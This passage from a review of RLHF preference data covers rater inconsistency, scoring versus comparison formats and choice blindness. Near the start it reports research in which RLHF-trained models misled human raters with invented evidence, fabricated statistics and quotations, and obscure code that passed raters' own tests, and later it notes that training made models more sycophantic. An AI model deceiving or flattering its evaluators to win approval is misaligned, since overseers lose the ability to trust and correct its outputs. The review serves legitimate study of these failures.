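| Wrong answers that raters approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, the models' answers were hardly more correct, yet raters approved of them more often. The raters were already weak checkers before RLHF, with error rates of 41 to 43% on two-option questions, where random guessing gives 50%. After RLHF with the reward model trained on verdicts, the raters' error rate rose above 50%.

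Between 71% and 90% of the raters, depending on the setting, made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible raters can't explain the result. A lack of effort doesn't explain it either, since the programming raters spent 558 seconds on each program from the trained model, compared with 540 on each from the original, and wrote slightly more tests.

The raters' comments help explain what had changed. Both reading models made up evidence, but the original model's inventions sometimes made no sense and its arguments often contradicted themselves. The trained model argued consistently and supplied convincing statistics and quotations. The trained programming model wrote more tangled programs with fewer helper functions, so the raters had to rely on their own tests, which the programs tended to pass. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the prepared tests but every test the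 rater wrote. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the prepared tests and was clear enough for the rater to find the error.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true verdicts, which no developer would have for most questions. Correctness rose, and wrong answers misled raters far less often than after training on the imitation rewards. This suggests that the imitation rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning as such.

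### A reward model that never saw the story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll went through the study's code and found faults serious enough to undermine its main conclusion. Carroll had also co-led the experiment with simulated users. The three accept that training for approval can reward misleading people, but they doubt that the study they checked shows it happening in ordinary RLHF.

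In the reading task, the reward models received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. The model in training saw little of the story either, because the code cut each one to about 480 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, it judged that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer had enough information to answer the question. In their rerun, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. Since the model usually couldn't find the right answer and its reward didn't depend on finding it, it could improve only by becoming more persuasive.

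They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version of the reading task with the full stories restored. They used a newer model, Llama 3.1, that could handle the length, and told it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original study had found almost no improvement.

In their summary, they attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but another of their runs counts against this. They defined reward hacking as accuracy falling as the reward rose. When they kept the newer model and removed the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance, as they expected, but it did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn the right answers, but the choice of model or the instruction to reason must also have affected whether it learned to exploit the reward.

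Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the part with human raters. They found milder problems in the programming task, where the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have favoured the dense style that raters found hard to read. They did not retrain that model without these limits, so they can't say how much of the effect would remain.

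The original team told them in correspondence that the missing information was part of the design, since people who check answers in practice also work from limited information. This defense has some merit, because the raters had three minutes with a 5,000-token passage that takes about a quarter of an hour to read at 250 words a minute. But the raters could search the passage for a quotation, which the reward model could not do. The original paper also didn't mention the missing text and presented the setup as standard.

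The human measurements hold despite the critique. People paid to be right approved 65 to 70% of the trained model's wrong answers in the reading task. But the critique does weaken the claim that a competently run RLHF pipeline would produce such a model. A developer who gave both models the full text might train one that wins approval mostly by being correct, at least on questions it can answer correctly. On harder questions, it would be in the same position as the model given the shortened story.

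Because the raters worked under time limits, they represent hired annotators working through a queue fairly well, but users less well. Users have no time limit and may know the subject better than any annotator, but they aren't paid to find mistakes and often ask because they don't know the answer.

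## Star ratings against side-by-side choices

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected star ratings and pairwise comparisons of the same answers and found that they often conflict, with the higher-rated answer not always winning the comparison. This suggests that the two methods measure different things, but different people gave the ratings and the choices, which makes the conflict harder to interpret. The result is also an early one, from models that are now outdated.

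### The same answers in two formats

Alpaca-7B, a small model, wrote the answers. Thirteen workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, scored 1,000 answers one at a time from 1 to 7. Another 13 saw the same answers in 500 pairs and picked the better one or called them equal. Four workers judged each answer or pair, and the researchers combined three of the four judgements, picked at random.

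The researchers then turned each pair of scores into a choice. Scores of 6 and 5 counted as a win for the first answer, and two 5s counted as a tie. The table shows how often each combination of verdicts occurred.

| | Choice: tie | Choice: first answer | Choice: second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores: tie | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Scores: first answer better | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Scores: second answer better | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

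Star ratings and side-by-side choices led to different verdicts on 59.4% of pairs. Most of these conflicts, covering 45% of all pairs, were a tie in one format and a winner in the other. The two formats produced opposite winners on only 14.2% of pairs, though that is a third of the pairs where both produced a winner. When GPT-3.5 did the same two tasks on 42,000 pairs, it gave different verdicts on 58% and opposite winners on 9%.

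The number of ties depends partly on the procedure. Workers who compared answers were told to use the "equal" button sparingly. Those who scored answers saw one at a time, so they couldn't try to avoid ties. About 80% of the answers scored above 4, so most of them shared three values. Rounding may have added ties. When Bansal and colleagues measured agreement between raters, they rounded the average of three scores to a whole number. If they did the same here, averages of 5.67 and 6.33 both became 6.

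Much of the conflict may also come from disagreement between raters, which occurs even within one format. In the comparison task, a fourth worker agreed with the verdict of the other three 62.7% of the time, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. By the same count, verdicts from the two formats agreed 63.1% of the time, so changing the format altered the verdict about as often as asking one more person did. This comparison slightly understates the effect of format, because a verdict from three workers is less noisy than one worker's vote, and two such verdicts should agree more often.

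In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had the same annotators, working for Nvidia, score two answers on five-point scales, then choose one and state how much better it was. The gap between the helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of the preference. But the annotators could see both answers while scoring and chose straight afterwards, so they had good reason to make their scores and choices match. Even so, they showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores, which suggests that comparisons pick up differences too small for a five-point scale.

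### Why the rival answer matters

Someone who scores a single answer has to decide what a 5 means, and one person's 5 may be another's 6. Comparing two answers requires no scale. Strengths and faults that both answers share don't affect the choice, so the rater focuses on the differences.

One of Bansal and colleagues' examples shows how this can reverse a verdict. The instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people, using the word "peeling". Neither answer contained a blank. One was a short, dull question, and the other was a long story about two people and an orange, which gave away its own answer. The scorers checked each answer against the instructions and gave the short one 4, 4 and 5, and the long one 2, 1 and 2. Yet two of the three people who compared the answers chose the long one, one of whom found the short one "kind of boring in comparison".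 Both answers had failed the main requirement, so that requirement didn't help people choose between them.

Comparisons don't always favour the livelier answer. Bansal and colleagues report in their abstract that raters scored denser answers higher but preferred accuracy when comparing. Which quality counts for more in a comparison probably depends on how the two answers differ.

Psychologists call a similar effect a preference reversal. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic demonstrated it with gambles in 1971. Suppose one bet offers a 90% chance of $10 and another a 10% chance of $90. Many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot when asked to price each one. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people setting a price start from the size of the prize and adjust too little for the odds, while people choosing between bets give the odds more weight. They found reversals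 within individuals, but Bansal and colleagues compared two groups of people, so the Bansal study can't show how many individuals would have reversed.

Bansal and colleagues also tried a hybrid in which raters saw both answers and gave each a score from 1 to 7. On 58% of 500 pairs, this led to a different verdict than scoring the answers one at a time. Seeing both answers together may matter more than whether the rater gives a number or a choice. But the researchers didn't repeat the original scoring, so we can't tell how much of the 58% is noise.

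### The format can change which model wins

Bansal and colleagues next trained one reward model on scores and another on choices. They used GPT-3.5's judgements because they had too few human ones. Alpaca wrote 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model picked the one it ranked highest. Human workers judged these picks against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate, compared with picking an answer at random.

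| How workers judged the answers | Reward model trained on scores | Reward model trained on choices |
|---|---|---|
| By choosing between them | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| By scoring each one | +5.0 | +4.3 |

The reward model trained on choices was clearly ahead when workers compared answers, but not when they scored them. With scoring, the other model led by 0.7 points, which is too small a difference to count as a win on 553 instructions.

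The result reversed more clearly with the test format when the researchers used a smaller reward model and had GPT-3.5 judge the answers. Training on scores won 47.7% to 42.0% when GPT-3.5 scored the answers, and training on choices won 47.3% to 43.9% when it compared them. GPT-3.5 had also supplied the training data, so each reward model may have learned GPT-3.5's tendencies in that format. A developer who trains and tests in a single format could mistake this effect for a better model.

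### Comparisons overreact and scores miss differences

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have mostly tested the two formats on LLM judges. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, then rewrote the losing answer to make it more assertive, wordy or flattering. The rewriting changed the winner in about 35% of side-by-side comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when the judge scored each answer separately.

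They also gave the judges pairs of answers that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well. The judges gave both answers the same score in 85 to 93% of pairs, depending on the judge. When comparing the answers side by side, the judges could call a tie but did so in only 2 to 7% of pairs, even though they were instructed to consider only formatting. Similarly, in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges picked winners between answers with almost equal scores and often picked a different winner when asked again.

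A judge that gives everything the same score would also pass Tripathi and colleagues' tests, so scores also need testing on pairs where one answer really is better. *PersEvalBench* (2026) contains 403 pairs in which one answer appropriately uses what the model knows about the user and the other doesn't. Five LLM judges, scoring from 1 to 5, gave the better answer a higher score in 63.0% of pairs, tied the two in 35.9%, and scored the worse answer higher in about 1%. When they compared the answers directly, they chose the better one 89.0% of the time and the worse one about 11% of the time. Scoring rarely put the worse answer first, but comparisons were more accurate overall, since breaking the tied scores at random would raise scoring's accuracy to only about 81%.

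People may not behave like LLM judges, but there is some evidence that comparisons also help human experts agree. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts scored and compared the same paintings, and their rankings agreed more when based on comparisons than on scores. But the comparisons gave no common unit for different categories of painting. Comparing landscapes with each other and portraits with each other can't show whether the best landscape is better than the best portrait.

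### What a choice leaves out

The lack of a common unit also causes problems in training. Suppose a model can answer with strategy A or strategy B. A's answers are better by 1 point on 60% of prompts, and B's are better by 5 points on the other 40%. Raters who always recognise the better answer will choose A in 60% of comparisons, even though B is better by an average of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 points.

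The loss arises when the model can't tell the two kinds of prompt apart and has to favour one strategy throughout. If it could tell them apart, comparisons would be enough to teach it to use each strategy where it works best.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that no training method based only on comparisons can rule out this kind of loss. They assume that every answer has a true numerical value, that raters never make mistakes, and that developers can collect unlimited comparisons. They also treat a pretrained model as a fixed set of strategies, so that post-training only teaches it which strategy to use for each prompt. The model will receive far more prompts than it has strategies or internal categories for sorting prompts.

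Under these assumptions, for any pretrained model and any training method, there is some set of true values for which the trained model falls far short of the best one available. The shortfall is a factor that grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of strategies, so quadrupling the strategies at least doubles the factor. This is a worst case, and nobody knows how many strategies a real model has, so the proof doesn't predict how much a given product loses.

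Raters' mistakes can partly solve the problem. If their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, they pick the better answer 73% of the time when it is ahead by 1 point and 99.3% of the time when it is ahead by 5. B then wins about 56% of all comparisons in the example, so the majority favours the right strategy. Zhao and colleagues reply that developers can't verify that raters' inconsistency follows this formula. They also prove that a large loss remains possible if an answer's chance of winning is instead its share of the two answers' combined value. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, add that most datasets contain only one comparison of each pair, so a developer can't see how often raters would disagree.

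Zhao and colleagues think this loss helps to explain why RLHF has improved reasoning less than training on checkable answers has. Reasoning models often backtrack, going back over a step to correct it. Backtracking usually makes an answer longer without improving it, but occasionally corrects a wrong one, much as strategy B loses often but wins by a large margin when it does win. For each of 50 reasoning questions, the researchers paired a correct answer that backtracked with one that didn't. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human rater, usually chose the direct answer. The test leaves out cases where backtracking would have turned a wrong answer into a right one, so it shows only that Gemini tends to choose against backtracking when it isn't needed.

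The 60% and 40% in the example could also be groups of users. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang study this case in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) and question whether training on comparisons satisfies users even on average.

### Recovering the strength of a preference

One remedy is to tell raters to call a tie unless one answer is much better. In the example, they would call A's 1-point wins ties, and B would win every other comparison. Zhao and colleagues warn that this works only where a coarse idea of success is enough. They see more promise in adding a small number of scores to the comparisons, for instance by flagging especially bad answers. In theory, the number of scores needed grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies, so a million strategies would require only four times as many scores as a thousand.

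The scores would have to reflect the true value of an answer, and star ratings may not. Whitfill and Slocum point out that the steps on such a scale have no fixed size, so five stars need not be five times as good as one. They asked five people how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, and collected more than 25,000 of these judgements. The raters reported that this took 6 to 10% longer than simply choosing. A model trained on the payments predicted new ones with 56% less error than a model trained on choices. That test favours the payment data, because both models had to predict payments. The payments were also hypothetical, and Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants gave prices that contradicted their choices.

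A scale with more steps can carry more information, but only if raters use the steps consistently. Nvidia's annotators chose from six grades of preference, ranging from the first answer being "much better" to the second being "much better". Their raw agreement was 0.49 on a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. It rose to 0.84 after the team discarded outlying judgements and the 10% of pairs with the widest disagreement.

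The training method also has to make good use of the extra detail. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues tested their reward models on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. A model trained without the strength of preferences scored 91.5. When the team required the gap in reward to match the stated strength, the score stayed at 91.5. When they gave strong preferences more weight in training, the score rose to 92.7.

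Rating an answer on several scales can show why it is bad. Nvidia's annotators rated helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, so a developer could tell a wrong answer from one that was only too long. Separate ratings also let developers change how much each quality counts without collecting new data, but somebody still has to choose those weights.

The extra scales didn't produce a better reward model overall. A model trained to predict all five ratings scored 92.4 on RewardBench, compared with 93.0 for one trained on helpfulness alone. The five-scale model did slightly better on the hardest chat questions, scoring 85.5 against 84.2. Training first on helpfulness scores and then on choices weighted by strength of preference gave 93.7 overall, a small gain over either format alone.

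## Raters asked the same question twice

Star ratings and side-by-side choices conflict partly because different people judged the answers, but one person may also judge the same answer differently on another day. Test-retest agreement is how often a person gives the same judgement when asked again later. Most RLHF datasets can't be used to measure it, because a rater rarely sees the same answer twice.

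### Ten people, three days later

For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), researchers paid people to compare pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT questions. The model had access to personal details about the participant when it wrote one answer in each pair, but not the other. Participants could rate one answer much better or slightly better, or the two about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

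| First choice | Preferred the same answer again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The 68% agreement would arise if each rater had a stable leaning towards one answer in every pair and each judgement matched that leaning 80% of the time. Two judgements agree when both match the leaning or both miss it, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. One recorded choice in five would then go against the rater's own leaning. Under this simple model, the 58.6% agreement for slight preferences implies that a judgement matches the leaning about 71% of the time, so nearly three choices in ten would go against it.

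This model ignores ties. A participant who preferred one answer at first and later called the two about the same counts as disagreeing with themselves. In the study's main data, 18% of judgements were ties. If the repeats had the same share, 13 or 14 of the 24 mismatches would have involved a tie, and the other 10 or 11 would have been reversals.

The sample is also small. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 78%, and the real uncertainty is larger because only ten people supplied them. The gap between slight and strong preferences could be due to chance. People may also have less settled views on how a chatbot should use their personal details than on whether an answer is correct.

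The researchers left slight preferences out when they trained and tested a model to predict people's choices. The model was right 72.8% of the time, which they describe as approaching the 73.9% retest agreement. A predictor could exceed the retest figure, because two noisy judgements agree with each other less often than either agrees with the rater's underlying leaning. Under the same simple model of rater noise, 73.9% agreement means that each judgement matches the leaning about 85% of the time, so a predictor that always picked the rater's underlying leaning would be right equally often.

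### Near-duplicates in two public datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues searched existing data for unplanned retests. They used a language model to measure how close prompts were in meaning, then picked out pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

Ghafouri and colleagues used two datasets. In the first, PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries chatted with language models and scored the answers. They moved a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded its position as a number from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). In the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people scored the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100, without seeing any answers. No prompt appeared twice in PluriHarms,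 so Ghafouri and colleagues accepted pairs with a similarity of 0.7, instead of the 0.9 they required for PRISM.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs rated by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs with scores at least 15 points apart | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Inconsistent share for the median rater | 56.4% | 36.7% |

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that typical raters are routinely inconsistent, not just a few unreliable ones. The paper's appendices make its figures much less convincing.

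In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved identical answers. In the other 71, the rater scored two different texts, which may have deserved different scores. The median of 56.4% also appears to come from a much larger set. An appendix reports 43,933 similar pairs, of which 54.9% were inconsistent. PRISM's participants scored up to four models' answers to each opening prompt. Four answers make six pairs, so the dataset's 8,011 conversations could supply about 48,000 pairs. The larger set therefore probably consists mostly of different answers to the same prompt, which raters are supposed to score differently.

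Even the identical answers may not show a rater scoring the same text at two different times. After the opening prompt, each participant stayed with one model and scored two of its answers at every turn. A model sometimes writes the same text twice. One rater thanked the model for its advice and gave scores of 100 and 50 to identical replies that mentioned investing money. That exchange is unlikely to have happened in two separate conversations, so the rater probably saw both copies at once. Four of the nine PRISM examples in the paper include a score of exactly 50. If the slider started in the middle, some of these raters may never have moved it.

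The PluriHarms figure has a different problem, which is that the similar prompts it compares could differ in harm by design. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two. All 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues considered only three of these pairs equivalent. In each of the other four, they expected raters to find one prompt more harmful, for instance because it asked for a more graphic story about cruelty to a cat. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the rater had scored the more harmful prompt higher by more than 15 points, and the appendix classes those same cases as consistent.

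The three equivalent pairs give the cleanest evidence. Raters scored the two wordings within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time, 16 to 30 points apart 12.5% of the time, and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. In one pair, both prompts asked how to raise a nuclear reactor's power while defeating its safety systems, and one rater scored them 100 and 0.

A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and some raters may reasonably have disagreed. For example, one of the computer security prompts asks for "detailed steps", while the other asks how a researcher would find weaknesses "without exploiting them".

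The share of inconsistent ratings also depends on the 15-point threshold, which Ghafouri and colleagues chose because it is roughly one standard deviation of the differences between a rater's scores. It is about a seventh of the slider's length, and because the slider shows no numbers, someone trying to repeat a score could easily miss by that much. When the team instead required a difference of at least two of the rater's own standard deviations, the inconsistent share of a wider set of PluriHarms pairs fell from 37% to 15%.

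### No opinion, or one formed on the spot

Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four kinds, two of which come from older research on surveys and decisions. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when an interviewer repeated a political question months later. He called such answers non-attitudes because they seemed to have no opinion behind them. Paul Slovic, who had helped demonstrate preference reversals, argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations come to mind.

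The team then classified the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, answer and model were identical but the scores differed by at least 15 points.

| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Example, with one person's scores | Cases | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion, but the task demands a score | A greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Leave out or give less weight |
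| Constructed preference | An opinion formed on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | A misread answer or a confusing task | A model that only repeated the user's message: 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | A real view, perhaps still unsettled | A model that agreed with a political statement: 63 and 85 | 1 | Use for training |

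The team had selected all 44 cases for their inconsistency, so these counts don't show how common each kind is in ordinary ratings. Most genuine preferences would never enter the sample, because they should usually stay the same.

The classification also depends on what the researchers thought people could care about. When they couldn't imagine a preference about an exchange, they generally classified the scores as a non-attitude. All 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges ended up in that category. The researchers present this as support for their scheme, but it follows largely from how they classified the cases. A rater might dislike cheerful greetings, although that wouldn't explain giving both a 10 and a 100. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a very unstable constructed preference can look the same as having no opinion.

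People's general wishes may be steadier than their ratings. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years and showed them what they had originally written about how AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Asking them to write it again would have been a stronger test, because people readily endorse what they believe to be their own past choices, even when someone has swapped those choices for different ones.

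The returning participants also talked with four models at once, then scored and ranked them. They gave the same model the top score and the top rank in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% by chance. They gave the scores and rankings only moments apart, so people can contradict themselves even without a gap of days.

### When a changing answer is a weak preference

Raters who answer inconsistently may still have a preference. A person who chooses A over B three times out of four has a weak preference for A, and would repeat their previous choice 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula allows for this by turning a 75% chance of choosing A into a score gap of about 1.1.

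Ghafouri and colleagues accept this argument for many constructed preferences and agree that training on them can be defensible. But they say it doesn't cover people who have no preference, or people whose answers depend on something the model shouldn't learn, such as the wording of a prompt or the order of the answers.

Having no preference is probably the less serious of the two problems in a comparison task. Suppose 90% of raters prefer A, which gives a score gap of 2.2. If a fifth of the raters click at random instead, A's share falls to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%, and the gap falls to 1.5. The reward model still learns to prefer A, but less strongly.

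Wording can push many raters' scores in the same direction, so their errors don't cancel. In the reactor pair, the average harm score was 80 for one wording and 65 for the other, and adding raters would not have removed the difference. In the computer security pair, 22% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, but changes in opposite directions cancelled almost completely, leaving averages of 48 and 49. The third pair, about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, averaged 6 for both wordings. Three pairs are too few to tell which pattern is more common.

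### Consistent people who disagree

A rater can be consistent and still disagree with other raters. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators scored the similarity of two answers on a five-point scale. After a substantial delay, they scored some pairs again with the answers in reverse order, and every new score was within one point of the old one. This is a lenient test, since random scores would be that close 52% of the time.

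The same annotators agreed much less with one another. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.61 for similarity of form and only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. They were judging similarity rather than preference, but the results show that people can answer consistently when asked the same question twice and still disagree with one another.

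Published agreement rates for preferences are also well below 100%. In OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In Bansal and colleagues' comparison task, the rate was 62.7%. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the tasks and the ways of counting ties differ.

A single agreement rate can't distinguish inconsistency from real disagreement. Suppose two people have the same preferences, but each judgement matches those preferences only 80% of the time. They will agree on 68% of pairs. Two perfectly consistent people who have opposite preferences on 32% of pairs will also agree on 68%. Asking the first two again would help, because their errors would partly average out. The second two would only repeat their answers, and the developer would have to decide whose view the model should follow.

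Raw percentages can also overstate agreement. In a check for *PairPref* (2026), two annotators gave the same label 97.75% of the time, but both used one label for almost everything, so chance alone would have produced 97.77% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was −0.01. By contrast, if raters choose A and B equally often and never call a tie, chance agreement is 50%, and 68% agreement gives a kappa of 0.36.

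Li and colleagues treat disagreement about harm as information rather than error. Participants with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher harm scores, and more educated participants lower ones. Traits alone explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, or 7% when interactions between traits were included. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in how inconsistent raters were, so a developer can't use these traits to screen out inconsistent raters.

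### Pooling raters and removing them

The usual remedy for noisy judgements is to ask several people and take the majority. If three raters lean the same way and each answers in line with that leaning 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). For slight preferences, where each rater is right about 71% of the time, a majority of three is right 79% of the time, and it takes nine raters to reach 90%.

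This calculation assumes that raters' errors are independent. Suppose instead that every rater chooses wrongly on the same 10% of pairs because of a misleading feature, such as answer length, while their errors on the other pairs are independent. If each rater is still right 80% of the time overall, a majority of three is right 87% of the time. However many raters the developer adds, the majority is right at most 90% of the time.

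A developer could instead remove the least consistent raters. Ghafouri and colleagues report that doing so in PluriHarms flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points. They measured consistency within themes such as child harm or privacy, rather than on the near-duplicate pairs. For each rater, they divided the variance of scores within a theme by the variance of random sets of that rater's scores. A ratio well below 1 means the rater gave similar scores to prompts on the same theme. They interpret a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

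This measure can make a careful rater look inconsistent. Suppose every theme contains prompts ranging from harmless to dangerous, and one rater scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. That rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across the whole dataset, so the ratio is near 1. Another rater gives 90 to anything about children and 20 to anything about money, whatever the prompt asks for. The second rater gets a much lower ratio and looks more consistent. Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts with different degrees of harm, so this could have affected their results.

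The headline numbers also overstate the effect of removing raters:

- The 13.2 points are the difference between the average scores of the more consistent half of raters and the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points.
- The team simulated majority votes by drawing five raters at a time. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label for 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two.

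Some of those 17 labels may have changed by chance. Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts, on which two groups of five raters could easily reach different majorities. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how often two groups drawn from the same pool would disagree.

If the 11.3% holds up, removing the less consistent raters to clean the data would also make the labels stricter, because the more consistent raters, by this measure, gave higher harm scores. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this would produce a better reward model.

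They also recommend showing raters 5 to 8% of their items twice, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but even 20 is too few to judge an individual. If the true agreement rate is 68%, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points. The 500 repeats in the whole project would measure average agreement to within about 4 points. Repeats are therefore more useful for finding the kinds of question people can't answer consistently than for identifying bad raters. For those questions, a developer could add an "unsure" button, which Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest.

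Noisy ratings can still improve a model. Kirk and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on the pooled PRISM ratings. In blind conversations two years after the original ratings, returning participants' odds of ranking the trained model first were 1.6 times their odds of ranking the untrained one first. The ratings must have reflected some preferences that people still held. Part of this was a preference for length, since the trained model wrote longer answers and its advantage shrank considerably when the researchers adjusted for that. Training on PRISM also made models more sycophantic.

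A second version also learned from each participant's own past ratings, but scored only 1.5 points higher out of 100 than the version trained on everyone's ratings. Kirk and colleagues suggest that most people want similar things from a chatbot. Alternatively, one person's few dozen ratings may be too inconsistent to show how their taste differs.

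## Written reasons and the swapped-answer experiment

When a rater scores the same greeting 10 and later 100, a developer may want to ask why, but the rater's written rationale may not give the real reason. Psychologists have doubted since the 1970s that people know why they prefer one thing to another.

### Explaining a choice after making it

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

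In another experiment, Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some copies left out a passage about the baby's messy crib, and the omission made no detectable difference to how strongly the scene affected readers. But 86% of those who read the passage said it had increased the impact, and those who hadn't read it predicted the same effect. The researchers concluded that both groups based their answers on a general theory of what moves readers rather than on observing their own minds.

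People tend to be right about their reasons when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. A programmer who rejects code because it crashes will probably say so, but a rater swayed by the order of two answers probably won't mention it. Order may have had a small effect in Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference data, where annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues point out that stronger models may instead have written more of the second answers.

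Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The stockings study also can't show which shoppers were influenced by position, since some would have picked the pair on the right anyway.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch people giving false reasons. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked the participant to explain the choice.

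Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26% when swaps they mentioned only in a later interview are included. Johansson and colleagues named this failure to notice choice blindness. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Digest that the interviews suggested people weren't just afraid to speak up.

People's reasons for choosing the swapped faces were as confident, detailed and emotional as their reasons for the faces they had chosen. Some people praised a feature that only the swapped face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others described the face they had originally chosen, praising a woman's smile, for example, while holding a photograph of a solemn woman.

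Giving reasons can also change the preference itself. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students rate strawberry jams. Those who analysed why they liked or disliked the jams agreed less with expert ratings than those who didn't. The difference suggests that the analysis changed the students' ratings, though experts may be a poor standard for what a student enjoys. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) explain that people's attitudes can shift when a reason against their original view happens to come to mind. They accept that the new attitude may be better informed, but think that people often form satisfactory preferences without analysing them.

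This makes it hard for developers to decide when to ask for a rationale. Writing one before choosing may change a rater's choice, and raters who write one afterwards may make up a reason for a choice that had some other cause.

### Fifty raters and 200 swapped answers

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted the face experiment to chatbot answers. Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Each compared 20 pairs of short answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons. After half of their choices, participants saw a new page with one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked to justify the choice in writing. Four times per person, the answer shown was the one they had rejected.

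Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unreported. In one case, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose an answer explaining that Venus shines in the morning sky and came to be linked with the Devil. The next page showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky aside from the moon and the sun. The participant praised it for "specific and accurate information" about how bright Lucifer is compared with the moon and the sun. The chosen answer had called Venus bright but had not compared it with either.

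Wu sorted the justifications by which answer they described. Three groups cover the unreported swaps.

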